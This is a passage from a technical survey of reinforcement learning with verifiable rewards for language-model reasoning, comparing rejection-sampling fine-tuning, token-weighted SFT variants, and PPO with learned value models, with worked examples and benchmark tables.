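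Two studies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B allow a rough comparison, since both took their problems from the NuminaMath collection. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained the model on 100,000 solutions from the collection, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 40.1% to 54.0%. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained it on its own correct answers, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 77.4%. Xiong and colleagues also sampled new answers as the model improved and tuned the training settings for each method, so the source of the solutions was not the only difference between the studies.

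### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a model on its own accepted samples. In each round, the model samples several completions for every problem in a batch, the verifier scores them, and SFT trains the model on those with a reward of 1. The next round samples from the updated model. In the running example, completions 2 and 5 become targets and the other six are discarded. On average, the model has to generate four completions for each target at $p=0.25$ and 200 at $p=0.005$.

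*STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022) was an early version. As Xiong and colleagues describe it, the model wrote only one solution per problem, and each round restarted from the original model instead of continuing from the latest one. When the model got a problem wrong, the researchers gave it the correct answer, asked for reasoning that led there, and trained on that reasoning too. This provides training examples for problems the model can't yet solve, but it can also teach the model to justify answers it did not work out. The method needs a model that already does better than chance, and GPT-2 was too weak for it even on arithmetic. It also works poorly on yes-or-no questions, because half of all guesses are right and many bad explanations end up in the training data.

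*Beyond Human Data* (2023) connects the loop to expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. The hidden part here is the solution that leads to a correct answer. The paper's method, ReST-EM, alternates between a Generate step and an Improve step. The Generate step draws from

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)}{p}$$

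which is the distribution of the old model's completions given that they are correct. Sampling and discarding the failures does exactly this. The Improve step fits the model to the samples with SFT. Because the sampling model stays fixed during the Improve step, developers can run generation and training as separate jobs, which makes the method easier to use with large models.

*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) notes that drawing the same number of samples for every problem fills the training set with easy problems. A problem with $p=0.75$ would produce six targets from eight samples, whereas the running example produces two. In *Aletheia* (2026), models trained with rejection sampling to judge code scored 51.2 when training used every accepted sample and 67.2 when it used at most five per problem.

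Developers now also use the method after reinforcement learning. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation model whose developers trained a specialist for each domain with GRPO. They then fine-tuned on good outputs from the specialists, because GRPO made poor use of correct answers that it rarely sampled. The gains were clearest when the model had to retrieve a larger set of relevant items.

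### The same update as a policy gradient

When the samples come from the current model, a step of SFT on the accepted ones is a step of the policy gradient. For the running example, the direction of the update is

$$\frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8} r_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

with $r_i=1$ for completions 2 and 5 and $r_i=0$ for the rest. This is the REINFORCE estimate with a 0/1 reward and no baseline. An SFT program would probably divide by the two accepted samples instead of all eight, which leaves the direction for this problem unchanged but makes the step four times as long.

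The match is exact only for the first step. After that, the model has changed and the samples come from an older version, $\mu$. The success probability of the updated model is then

$$p_\theta=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[r(x,y)\left(1+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

because $u\ge1+\log u$ for any positive $u$. Apart from constants, the right-hand side is what SFT on accepted samples maximizes. The two sides are equal before the model moves. If training made every correct completion in the running example four times as likely, $p_\theta$ would be 1 but the right-hand side only 0.60. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) accordingly describes SFT as a stable but loose lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective.

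Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions is stable because it leaves out the rejected samples. Training that repeatedly lowers the log probability of a fixed wrong answer can go on forever and wreck the model, since the logarithm has no lower limit, whereas the probability of an accepted answer can't rise above 1. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that leaving out rejected samples also keeps the model close to the distribution that produced the samples, so it can make only limited progress before it has to sample again.

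### One gradient for SFT, rejection sampling, PPO and GRPO

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced GRPO, wrote all these methods as one gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t\frac{c_t}{|y|}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the completion. The methods differ in $\mathcal{D}$, the source of the text, and in $c_t$, a coefficient that sets how strongly to reinforce or discourage each token.

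| Method | Source of the text | Coefficient $c_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | A fixed dataset | 1 |
| Offline rejection sampling | The starting model | 1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not |
| Online rejection sampling | The current model | 1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not |
| PPO | The current model | The token's advantage, estimated with a value model |
| GRPO | The current model | The advantage relative to the group, plus a KL term |

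The entries for PPO and GRPO assume one update per batch of samples, which removes the clipping from the formulas. Advantages can be negative, so PPO and GRPO can make a token less likely, which neither SFT nor rejection sampling does directly.

To test whether the source of the samples matters, Shao and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on accepted samples drawn either once from the starting model or continually from the current one (online). The two versions did about equally well early on, when the models were still nearly the same. Later, the online version did clearly better on both benchmarks.

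GRPO did better still, which Shao and colleagues attribute to coefficients that vary in size and sign. But their GRPO run used a learned reward model, while rejection sampling used a rule that checked the answer. GRPO therefore had both graded rewards and negative examples, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

Wu and colleagues' results also suggest that sampling answers only once, before training, limits SFT. They drew four answers to each of 100,000 questions from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and kept about 140,000 correct ones. SFT on these answers averaged 24.0% on five mathematics benchmarks, while GRPO, which sampled from the current model throughout training, averaged 32.0%. Here too, GRPO learned from incorrect answers as well as correct ones, so the difference may not be due to sampling alone.

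### What rejected answers add

On average, rejected answers tell a single update nothing that the accepted ones do not. The chances of a right and a wrong answer sum to 1, so raising one is the same as lowering the other:

$$\nabla_\theta\,p=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(1-r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

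The difference appears when there are few samples and many updates. Suppose the model has three options for beginning the divisor problem, and two always lead to 24 while the third never does. The last two columns show how much each option's score changes after a single sample with a learning rate of 1.

| First step | Probability | Factoring sampled and accepted | Mistaken step sampled and rejected |
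|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 360 | 0.15 | +0.85 | +0.15 |
| List pairs of divisors | 0.10 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| A mistaken step | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

Over many samples, accepted-only and rejected-only training would both change the scores by +0.11, +0.08 and −0.19 on average. But accepting one factoring solution lowers the score of listing pairs, the other correct method. The model then samples factoring more often and reinforces it again, and after many updates it may hardly ever list pairs. Rejecting the mistaken step raises the scores of both correct methods. In a real model, rejecting one mistake would also raise the scores of other mistakes, because the probability it loses goes to all the alternatives in proportion to how likely they already are.

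Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derived this pattern for individual tokens and tested its consequences. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 is drawn, with eight samples per problem. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved with one attempt and with 256.

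| Samples used in training | MATH, 1 | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 | AIME 2025, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Accepted only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Rejected only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, accepted at one tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

The model trained only on mistakes scored within a point of GRPO on single attempts. Training only on accepted samples lowered the model's MATH score with 256 attempts by 5.7 points. The AIME results with 256 attempts are weaker evidence because the competition has only 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems.

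Training on rejected samples can help this much only if the model already favors good alternatives. Zhu and colleagues' second model, Qwen3-4B, already scored 94.5% on MATH in its thinking mode. They trained it with that mode switched off. Training on rejected samples alone raised its score to 94.0%, while training on accepted samples alone didn't improve it.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the test on three models and found that the result does not hold generally. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on only accepted or only rejected samples helped, but using both worked better. On a model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, either kind alone made the reasoning worse. Qwen3-8B-Base began guessing answers without working them out when trained only on accepted samples, while training only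 on rejected ones kept moving probability away from likely tokens until the model produced garbled text. Of the weightings they tried on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, giving accepted samples half the weight of rejected ones worked best.

With a single attempt per problem, a good implementation of accepted-only training is almost as accurate as GRPO. Xiong and colleagues added PPO's clipping to rejection sampling and reached an average of 56.1% on three benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, against 56.3% for GRPO. With a small Llama model, it reached 27.6%, against 28.4% for GRPO. Accepted-only training improved faster for the first 100 to 200 iterations, but the model's output became less varied and GRPO overtook it.

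Using rejected samples carelessly can be worse than discarding them. When Xiong and colleagues ran REINFORCE with a reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, it reached only 53.9% and 24.2%. Much of the harm came from problems on which every sample was wrong. Leaving out the problems with all answers wrong or all answers right raised the scores to 56.4% and 28.5%. Xu and colleagues' method for one-sided checks also skips problems on which every sample is wrong, and GRPO in effect does too, because its advantages are zero when all the rewards in a group are equal.

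*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that models learn much more from solutions that nearly succeed than from random errors, and trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. SFT can also use mistakes if a stronger model first corrects them or a label in the training text marks them as wrong.

### Giving tokens different weights

In 2025 and 2026 several groups tried to improve SFT itself by changing how much each target token counts. Most of these methods work on any target text, including solutions from a dataset. Wu and colleagues began by rewriting the SFT gradient as an average over the model's own samples:

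$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

In this form, SFT is a policy gradient whose reward $R(y)$ is $1/\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$ for an exact copy of the target and 0 for everything else, so less likely targets get larger rewards. Wu and colleagues attribute unstable training and poor generalization to this inverse-probability factor. Their argument is weaker than it looks, because the large reward only makes up for how rarely the model would sample the target. SFT supplies the target every time, and the gradient on a token's score never exceeds 1 in magnitude. SFT does still concentrate on unlikely tokens.

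Their remedy, called reward rectification, multiplies each token's loss by its current probability $q$, treated as a constant. The resulting method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), changes the push on the target token's score from $1-q$ to $q(1-q)$. The push falls from 0.99 to about 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.01, but only from 0.5 to 0.25 for a token with a probability of 0.5.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the NuminaMath solutions. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 21.3% to 23.6% with SFT and to 37.2% with DFT. With the 140,000 accepted samples from the smaller model as training data, SFT reached 24.0% and DFT reached 35.4%. But on factual questions, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. A fact the model hasn't learned consists of tokens to which it assigns low probability, and DFT gives those tokens almost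 no weight.

The weighting also creates a feedback loop, because a token that starts out likely gets a large weight, which makes it more likely and increases its weight again. In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) instead took the weights from a frozen copy of the starting model. One version, PriFT-mass, drops target tokens that rank low among the frozen model's predictions and weights the rest equally. They compared the methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the same five benchmarks and 16 samples per problem.

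| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Solved at least once in 16 samples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.0 | 64.1 |
| SFT | 23.5 | 55.5 |
| DFT | 35.9 | 53.9 |
| DFT with a KL penalty (Anchored SFT) | 35.9 | 60.9 |
| PriFT-mass | 40.7 | 69.6 |

DFT made the model more accurate but left it able to solve fewer problems than before training. The KL penalty recovered part of that loss. The frozen weights more than made up for it, but required 17% more computation over two passes through the data. The loss of variety also affects later training. Wang and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to several fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B-Base. The DFT version started ahead of the SFT version, at 36.4% against 23.2%, but finished behind it, at 39.6% against 42.7%. The PriFT-mass version finished at 47.7%.

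Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, give the most weight to tokens of middling probability. Their weight is

$$q\left[\log\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}\right]_+$$

where $\bar p$ is a constant, usually 0.93, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. A token with a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 1.29, and one that the model already predicts with a probability of 0.95 gets none. An unlikely token with a probability of 0.01 gets 0.07, which is little, but seven times what DFT gives it. The method did better than both SFT and DFT in mathematics and programming.

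Other methods limit how far SFT can move the model. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats every target token as an action with the same positive advantage and applies PPO's clipping, so a token stops contributing to the gradient once it has become much more likely. This method matched SFT on the kind of task used in training and did better on other tasks. The same paper tested importance-weighted SFT, which aims to tighten the lower bound that SFT maximizes. It multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability divided by its probability under a reference model, and limits this ratio to between 0.2 and 1.8. It trained similarly but scored lower, including 17.6% on AIME 2024. *Trust-Region Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) limits the gradient only on target tokens whose probability is below a threshold, and leaves the SFT loss unchanged for the rest.

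Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, describe many of these losses by the distribution that each one trains the model to match:

$$Q_t=\gamma_t\,\delta_{y^*_t}+(1-\gamma_t)\,\tilde\pi_t$$

The term $\delta_{y^*_t}$ puts all the probability on the target token, $\gamma_t$ is the weight given to that token, and $\tilde\pi_t$ spreads the remaining probability over alternatives. Ordinary SFT sets $\gamma_t=1$. DFT sets $\gamma_t=q$ and uses the model's own predictions as $\tilde\pi_t$, so when $q$ is low it reduces the weight on the target but adds no new information about the alternatives. Xie and colleagues' method, Target-SFT, keeps $\gamma_t=q$ but mixes a teacher model's predictions into $\tilde\pi_t$.

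| Model and training data | SFT | Weighted by probability, as in DFT | Distillation | Target-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 16.7 | 32.9 | 30.8 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OpenR1-Math | 40.6 | 32.2 | 47.4 | 49.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical reasoning | 47.4 | 38.6 | 41.9 | 47.7 |

The figures are average accuracies in percent. Weighting by probability nearly doubled the score in the first setting but lowered it by more than 8 points in the other two, so its benefit depends heavily on the model and the data. Target-SFT had the highest average in all ten settings that Xie and colleagues tried, but it beat SFT on the medical data by only 0.3 points. Target-SFT needs a teacher, usually the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Distillation used the same teacher, so it is a fairer comparison than SFT, and Target-SFT beat it by 2 to 7 points in these three settings.

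## PPO and the learned value model

Unlike SFT on accepted samples, PPO can give each token its own advantage, so a bad step in a long solution can get a lower advantage than the sound steps around it. PPO bases these advantages on the value model's predictions of the chance of success. It also uses each batch of samples for several updates and limits how much those updates can change the policy.

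### The clipped objective

Sampling long completions takes much of the time in reinforcement learning, so it pays to use each batch more than once. After the first update, however, the samples come from an older version of the model. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that repeating the plain policy gradient on the same samples often changed the policy destructively. Their alternative uses the importance ratio of each token, which is its probability under the model being updated divided by its probability under the model that sampled it:

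$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}$$

The ratio is 1 before the first update. If a token's probability has since risen from 0.50 to 0.65, the ratio is 1.3. Multiplying the token's advantage $A_t$ by the ratio allows for the change in the model, but the training program could then keep raising the objective by pushing the ratio further and further from 1. PPO therefore maximizes the average over all tokens of

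$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With the usual $\epsilon=0.2$, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The table shows the effect of clipping for the average advantages in the running example, which are 0.75 for a correct completion and −0.25 for a wrong one.

| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Remaining push on the token |
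|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +0.75 | 0.975 | 0.900 | 0.900 | None |
| 1.3 | −0.25 | −0.325 | −0.300 | −0.325 | Down |
| 0.7 | +0.75 | 0.525 | 0.600 | 0.525 | Up |
| 0.7 | −0.25 | −0.175 | −0.200 | −0.200 | None |

In the first row, the token belongs to a correct completion and has already become 30% more likely. Raising its probability further doesn't increase the objective, so its gradient is zero. In the second row, the token belongs to a wrong completion but has become more likely anyway, perhaps because it also appears in correct ones. The minimum here is the unclipped term, so the gradient still lowers the token's probability. If PPO used only the clipped term, the objective would be flat at −0.300 and this token would contribute no gradient to reverse the increase.

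Clipping only removes the incentive to move a ratio further. One large step, or the updates for other tokens, can still push a ratio past 1.2, where the objective is flat and provides no gradient to bring it back. Clipping still greatly improved results in Schulman and colleagues' tests on seven simulated robot tasks. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result, PPO averaged 0.82 with $\epsilon=0.2$ and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. The best of several KL penalties reached 0.74.

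### An advantage for each token

The value model is usually a language model with a new output layer that produces one number instead of token probabilities. Write $V_t$ for its prediction from the prompt and the tokens before token $t$. Generalized advantage estimation, the method PPO normally uses, starts from the surprise at each token:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-V_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward given at token $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the worth of later rewards. In RLVR, every $r_t$ is usually zero except the last, which is the verifier's reward $r$. With $\gamma=1$, then, $\delta_t$ is the change in the predicted chance of success when the model adds token $t$. At the last token, $T$, it is the reward minus the prediction. The advantage is a weighted sum of the surprises from token $t$ onward:

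$$A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later surprises count. If $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, every prediction after $V_t$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the sum collapses:

$$A_t=(V_{t+1}-V_t)+(V_{t+2}-V_{t+1})+\dots+(r-V_T)=r-V_t$$

A token's advantage is then the reward minus the predicted chance of success just before that token.

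Completion 3 in the running example gave the wrong answer, 12. Suppose it had three steps, each treated as a single token, and the value model predicted 0.25 before the first step, 0.60 before the second and 0.05 before the third.

| Step | Predicted chance before it | Advantage, $\lambda=1$ | Advantage, $\lambda=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 360 as $2^3\cdot3^2\cdot5$ | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.35 |
| Multiply 4 by 3, forgetting the factor of 2 that comes from the prime 5 | 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
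| Give the answer as 12 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The mistaken step gets the most blame. A single baseline of 0.25 for the whole problem would have given all three steps −0.25.

At $\lambda=1$ the correct factoring also gets a negative advantage, because this completion failed. But if 60% of completions that begin this way succeed, the advantage of factoring averages $0.6\cdot0.75-0.4\cdot0.25=0.35$ over many samples, the same value that $\lambda=0$ gives from a single completion. Setting $\lambda=0$ is less noisy, but it relies entirely on the predictions, and when they are wrong it pushes token probabilities in the wrong direction. At $\lambda=1$ the prediction serves only as a baseline, so a bad one makes the update noisier but leaves it correct on average.

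The value model learns alongside the policy by minimizing the squared difference between its predictions and a target. At $\lambda=1$ the target for every position is the final reward, so all three steps of completion 3 have a target of 0, and nothing in the data marks the second step as the mistake. The value model can learn that only by training on many completions. With enough of them, the prediction that minimizes the squared error at each point is the average final reward of completions that continue from there, which is the chance of success.

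### Tülu 3

Tülu 3, the first open recipe to use the name RLVR, used PPO for its RLVR stage. Lambert and colleagues released the models, which are built on Meta's Llama 3.1, along with their data and code. They trained the models first with SFT, then with direct preference optimization (DPO), and finally with RLVR. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. They also tried PPO for the preference stage, but it scored slightly lower than DPO and took about 28 hours on two machines, compared with 4 hours on one for DPO.

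The RLVR stage used 29,946 prompts. About half came from the training sets of MATH and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The rest were instructions with checkable constraints, as in IFEval. A correct completion received a reward of 10 and an incorrect one 0, and a completion that reached the length limit before its end marker received a penalty of 10. PPO ran with $\gamma=1$, $\lambda=0.95$ and $\epsilon=0.2$, and made four passes over each batch. Lambert and colleagues switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it would have moved the importance ratios away from 1 before any update.

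The value model started as a copy of a reward model trained on general preferences. The percentages below compare each model before and after RLVR.

| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| IFEval | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Safety (six tests) | 87.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Average of all 12 scores | 64.4 | 64.8 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

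The 8B model improved on all three skills it had practiced, but its overall average barely changed. These gains may be slightly overstated, because Lambert and colleagues chose the checkpoint that did best on MATH and IFEval. The 70B model had little left to gain on GSM8K. It also changed little during training, and its KL divergence from the starting model stayed well below 1, probably because Lambert and colleagues had lowered the learning rate after runs with higher rates drifted too far. A later 405B model gained more on MATH, rising from 59.9% to 67.3%.

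In smaller experiments on GSM8K, adding the reward model's scores to the verifier's reward gave worse GSM8K results than using the verifier's reward alone. It also made the test scores noisier, especially the average over all tests. In the same experiments, starting the value model from the reward model worked better than starting it from the policy. With a weaker KL penalty, the model moved further from its starting point and its average score usually fell.

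The final runs took 65 hours on 8 GPUs (520 GPU-hours) for the 8B model and 60 hours on 48 GPUs (2,880 GPU-hours) for the 70B model.

### Why value models fail on long reasoning

Tülu 3's completions were at most 2,048 tokens long. Models trained to reason at length write many thousands of tokens, and the same recipe failed for them. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model using PPO, with a value model initialized from a reward model and $\lambda=0.95$. Accuracy fell as soon as training began, and the completions became much shorter. The verifier did not give short answers higher rewards, so the cause had to lie in the advantages.

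One cause was initializing the value model from a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished responses, and it tends to give an unfinished one a lower score the more text is missing. A value model copied from it therefore predicts values that rise along the completion regardless of the content. Suppose they rise from 0.05 to 0.50. At $\lambda=1$, the advantage then falls from 0.95 for early tokens to 0.50 for late ones in a correct completion, and from −0.05 to −0.50 in a wrong one. Because later tokens have lower advantages in both cases, the policy learns to stop sooner.

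This seems compatible with Tülu 3, where the reward model was the better starting point for the value model. Tülu 3 compared it only with a copy of the policy, which had never learned to predict rewards, and used short completions, so the bias had fewer tokens over which to build up.

The other cause was $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a reward 100 tokens ahead is multiplied by $0.95^{100}\approx0.006$, and one 1,000 tokens ahead counts for almost nothing. The usual method computes the value model's targets with the same $\lambda$, so the targets for early tokens consist almost entirely of the value model's own predictions for later tokens. Errors in those predictions carry into its training, and the verifier's result has little effect on the early targets.

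Setting $\lambda$ to 1 restores the signal, but a value model can still fail to learn which steps matter. In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) plotted a value model's predictions along right and wrong solutions to ten mathematics problems. The curves for right and wrong solutions overlapped until shortly before the end, where the answer itself reveals the outcome, a pattern they call the tail effect. The value model therefore assigned no particular credit or blame to the decisive steps, which came much earlier.

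### Training the value model first, and with its own settings

Yuan and colleagues repaired PPO with two changes, calling the result Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). The first is value pretraining. Before training the policy, they freeze it, sample completions from it, and train only the value model on the final rewards. The prediction error drops quickly at first, as the predictions move into the right range, and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues think the value model learns which tokens are promising during the slow phase. In their tests, 100 steps of pretraining worked better than 50 or 150. After pretraining, the advantages were no longer biased toward early tokens, and the completions kept their length.

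The second change gives the two networks separate values of $\lambda$. The value model uses 1, so that the final reward reaches every position at full strength. The policy keeps 0.95, because noise harms policy gradients more than it harms the value model's regression. For the policy, every tested value below 1 outperformed 1. The paper also argues that the separate values introduce no extra bias, but its derivation only removes the baseline term $V_t$. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the advantage also includes predictions for later positions, and errors in those predictions still distort it.

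Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, extended the method by fitting the policy's $\lambda$ to the length $\ell$ of each completion:

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{0.05\,\ell}$$

This gives 0.80 for a completion of 100 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. The advantage then covers roughly the next 5% of the completion, whatever its length. In a completion of 10,000 tokens, the final reward has a weight of about 37% at 500 tokens before the end, but only about two billionths at the first token. The advantages for most tokens still depend on the value model's predictions. It therefore makes sense that, when the ByteDance researchers removed their seven changes to PPO one at a time, leaving out value pretraining did by far the most damage and brought back the original collapse. Giving both networks the same $\lambda$ did the second most damage.

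*VAPO* also changes how the policy is trained. It loosens the upper clipping limit, weights every token in the batch equally, and adds a small SFT loss on correct completions. It also samples 16 completions for each of 512 problems instead of one for each of 8,192. This worked slightly better for the same total number of samples, probably because the policy could learn from right and wrong answers to the same problem.

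Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, got PPO to work on long reasoning with far fewer changes. They set $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1, kept $\epsilon$ at 0.2 and dropped the KL penalty. The value model started from the same base model as the policy, with a new, randomly initialized output layer, so it inherited no biases from a reward model. For each batch of 128 problems with 64 completions each, the policy took one step, while the value model took 12 steps on smaller batches at five times the learning rate. The importance ratio is still 1 at the policy's first step on a batch, so with only one step, clipping had practically no effect on the policy.

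In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, $\lambda=0.95$ made the reward rise slowly and completion length fluctuate, while $\lambda=1$ was stable. VC-PPO got better results with a lower $\lambda$ for the policy. Batch size may explain the difference, because *Open-Reasoner-Zero* averaged 8,192 completions in every policy update, which leaves less noise for a lower $\lambda$ to remove. Results from both papers suggest training the value model on the final reward at full strength.

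### One prediction for each problem

Sequence-Level PPO (SPPO) gives up on judging individual tokens. Its value model reads only the problem and predicts the chance that the policy will solve it. Every token in the completion then gets the same advantage,

$$A=r-V(x)$$

In completion 3 of the running example, the correct factoring and the forgotten factor are therefore penalized equally. But the value model's task is much easier, and the final reward does not have to propagate back through thousands of predictions. PPO's clipped objective is unchanged and still uses a separate importance ratio for each token.

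The value model's predictions only need to be roughly right. On 200 problems it had not trained on, they correlated at 0.64 with the policy's success rate over 64 attempts. But they were too close to the middle, at about 0.5 for problems the policy almost never solved and 0.8 for those it almost always solved. Each wrong answer to a nearly impossible problem therefore gets an advantage of about −0.5, even though failure was expected. The resulting updates cancel out on average, but they add noise.

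*SPPO* also tried standard PPO with $\gamma=\lambda=1$, the settings that worked for Hu and colleagues. Training was unstable, and switching the value model to SPPO's loss did not help. *SPPO* sampled far fewer completions per update than Hu and colleagues did, which may explain part of the difference. The choice of $\lambda$ alone does not make a token-level value model reliable.

### Tracking the chance of success

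*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) measured how well a standard value model's predictions track changes in the chance of success within a solution. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with PPO at $\gamma=\lambda=1$ and ran the test at five points during training. Each time, the policy wrote eight solutions to each of 64 training problems. The researchers cut every solution off at nine places, from 10% to 90% of its length, and had the policy finish it up to 128 times from each place. The share of correct endings estimates the chance of success from that place. The researchers then checked whether the value model's prediction moved in the same direction as this estimate between neighboring places.

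The value model was right 50.3% of the time at the first check, which is about chance, and 45.9% at the last. In one solution, the policy correctly wrote that $\sin^2x=0$ but then wrongly claimed that the only solution was $x=0$. The estimated chance of success dropped by 0.99 after this error, while the value model's prediction rose by 0.04.

Such errors assign blame to the wrong steps. At $\lambda=1$, the advantages of two neighboring tokens differ by exactly the change in the value model's prediction between them. If the model had predicted 0.25, 0.10 and 0.30 for completion 3, the advantages would have been −0.25, −0.10 and −0.30, and the mistaken step would have received the least blame.

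Sampling noise is unlikely to be the main explanation for the low score, though it pulls any score toward 50% and some of the changes the researchers counted were small enough to be noise. In a separate test with a fixed policy, a standard value model was right 50.5% of the time, and only 51.2% of the time when they counted just the changes larger than their estimated error. A value model that tracks individual steps this poorly may still predict which problems are hard. That would make it a usable baseline for the problem as a whole, and may be why PPO can work without good token-level predictions.

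Their remedy, Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO), changes what the value model produces. By Bayes' rule, a token changes the log-odds of success by

$$\log\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}}-\log\frac{V_t}{1-V_t}=\log\frac{\Pr(y_t\mid\text{success})}{\Pr(y_t\mid\text{failure})}$$

where both probabilities on the right also depend on the text so far. In completion 3, factoring 360 raises the chance from 0.25 to 0.60, so the odds go from 1/3 to 3/2. This means that completions that end in success are 4.5 times as likely to take this step as those that fail. The forgotten factor lowers the chance from 0.60 to 0.05, which makes it 28.5 times as likely in a completion that fails.

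A standard value model predicts each $V_t$ separately. TPPO's value model outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the sum into a probability with the logistic function. The first number sets the starting odds, and each later one represents the change a token makes. The final reward is still the only training signal. But each number affects all the predictions after it, so the errors in all of those predictions help train it, and TPPO needs no extra samples and no labels for individual steps.

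With the policy held fixed, this predicted the direction correctly only 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard value model trained on the same loss. The gap grew to between 3.9 and 6.8 percentage points in the later part of full training runs. The improvement was much larger for the signs of the advantages, which agreed with the direct estimates 15 to 20 percentage points more often than in standard PPO. *TPPO* attributes the better training to following the changes more closely. However, the predictions also became more accurate at every position tested, which would improve the advantages even if the directions stayed near chance. The experiments used models of at most 9 billion parameters.

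### The cost of a second network

A value model as large as the policy doubles the memory needed for trained parameters, and both networks also need memory for their gradients and the optimizer's running averages. Tülu 3 kept a third network in memory, the frozen reference model for the KL penalty. VC-PPO and *Open-Reasoner-Zero* use no KL penalty, so they don't need this model.

The value model also takes computing time. It processes every completion once to make its predictions and again to train on the result, and value pretraining adds 50 to 100 steps of sampling before the policy begins to improve. But the value model never generates text, which is often the slowest part of training.

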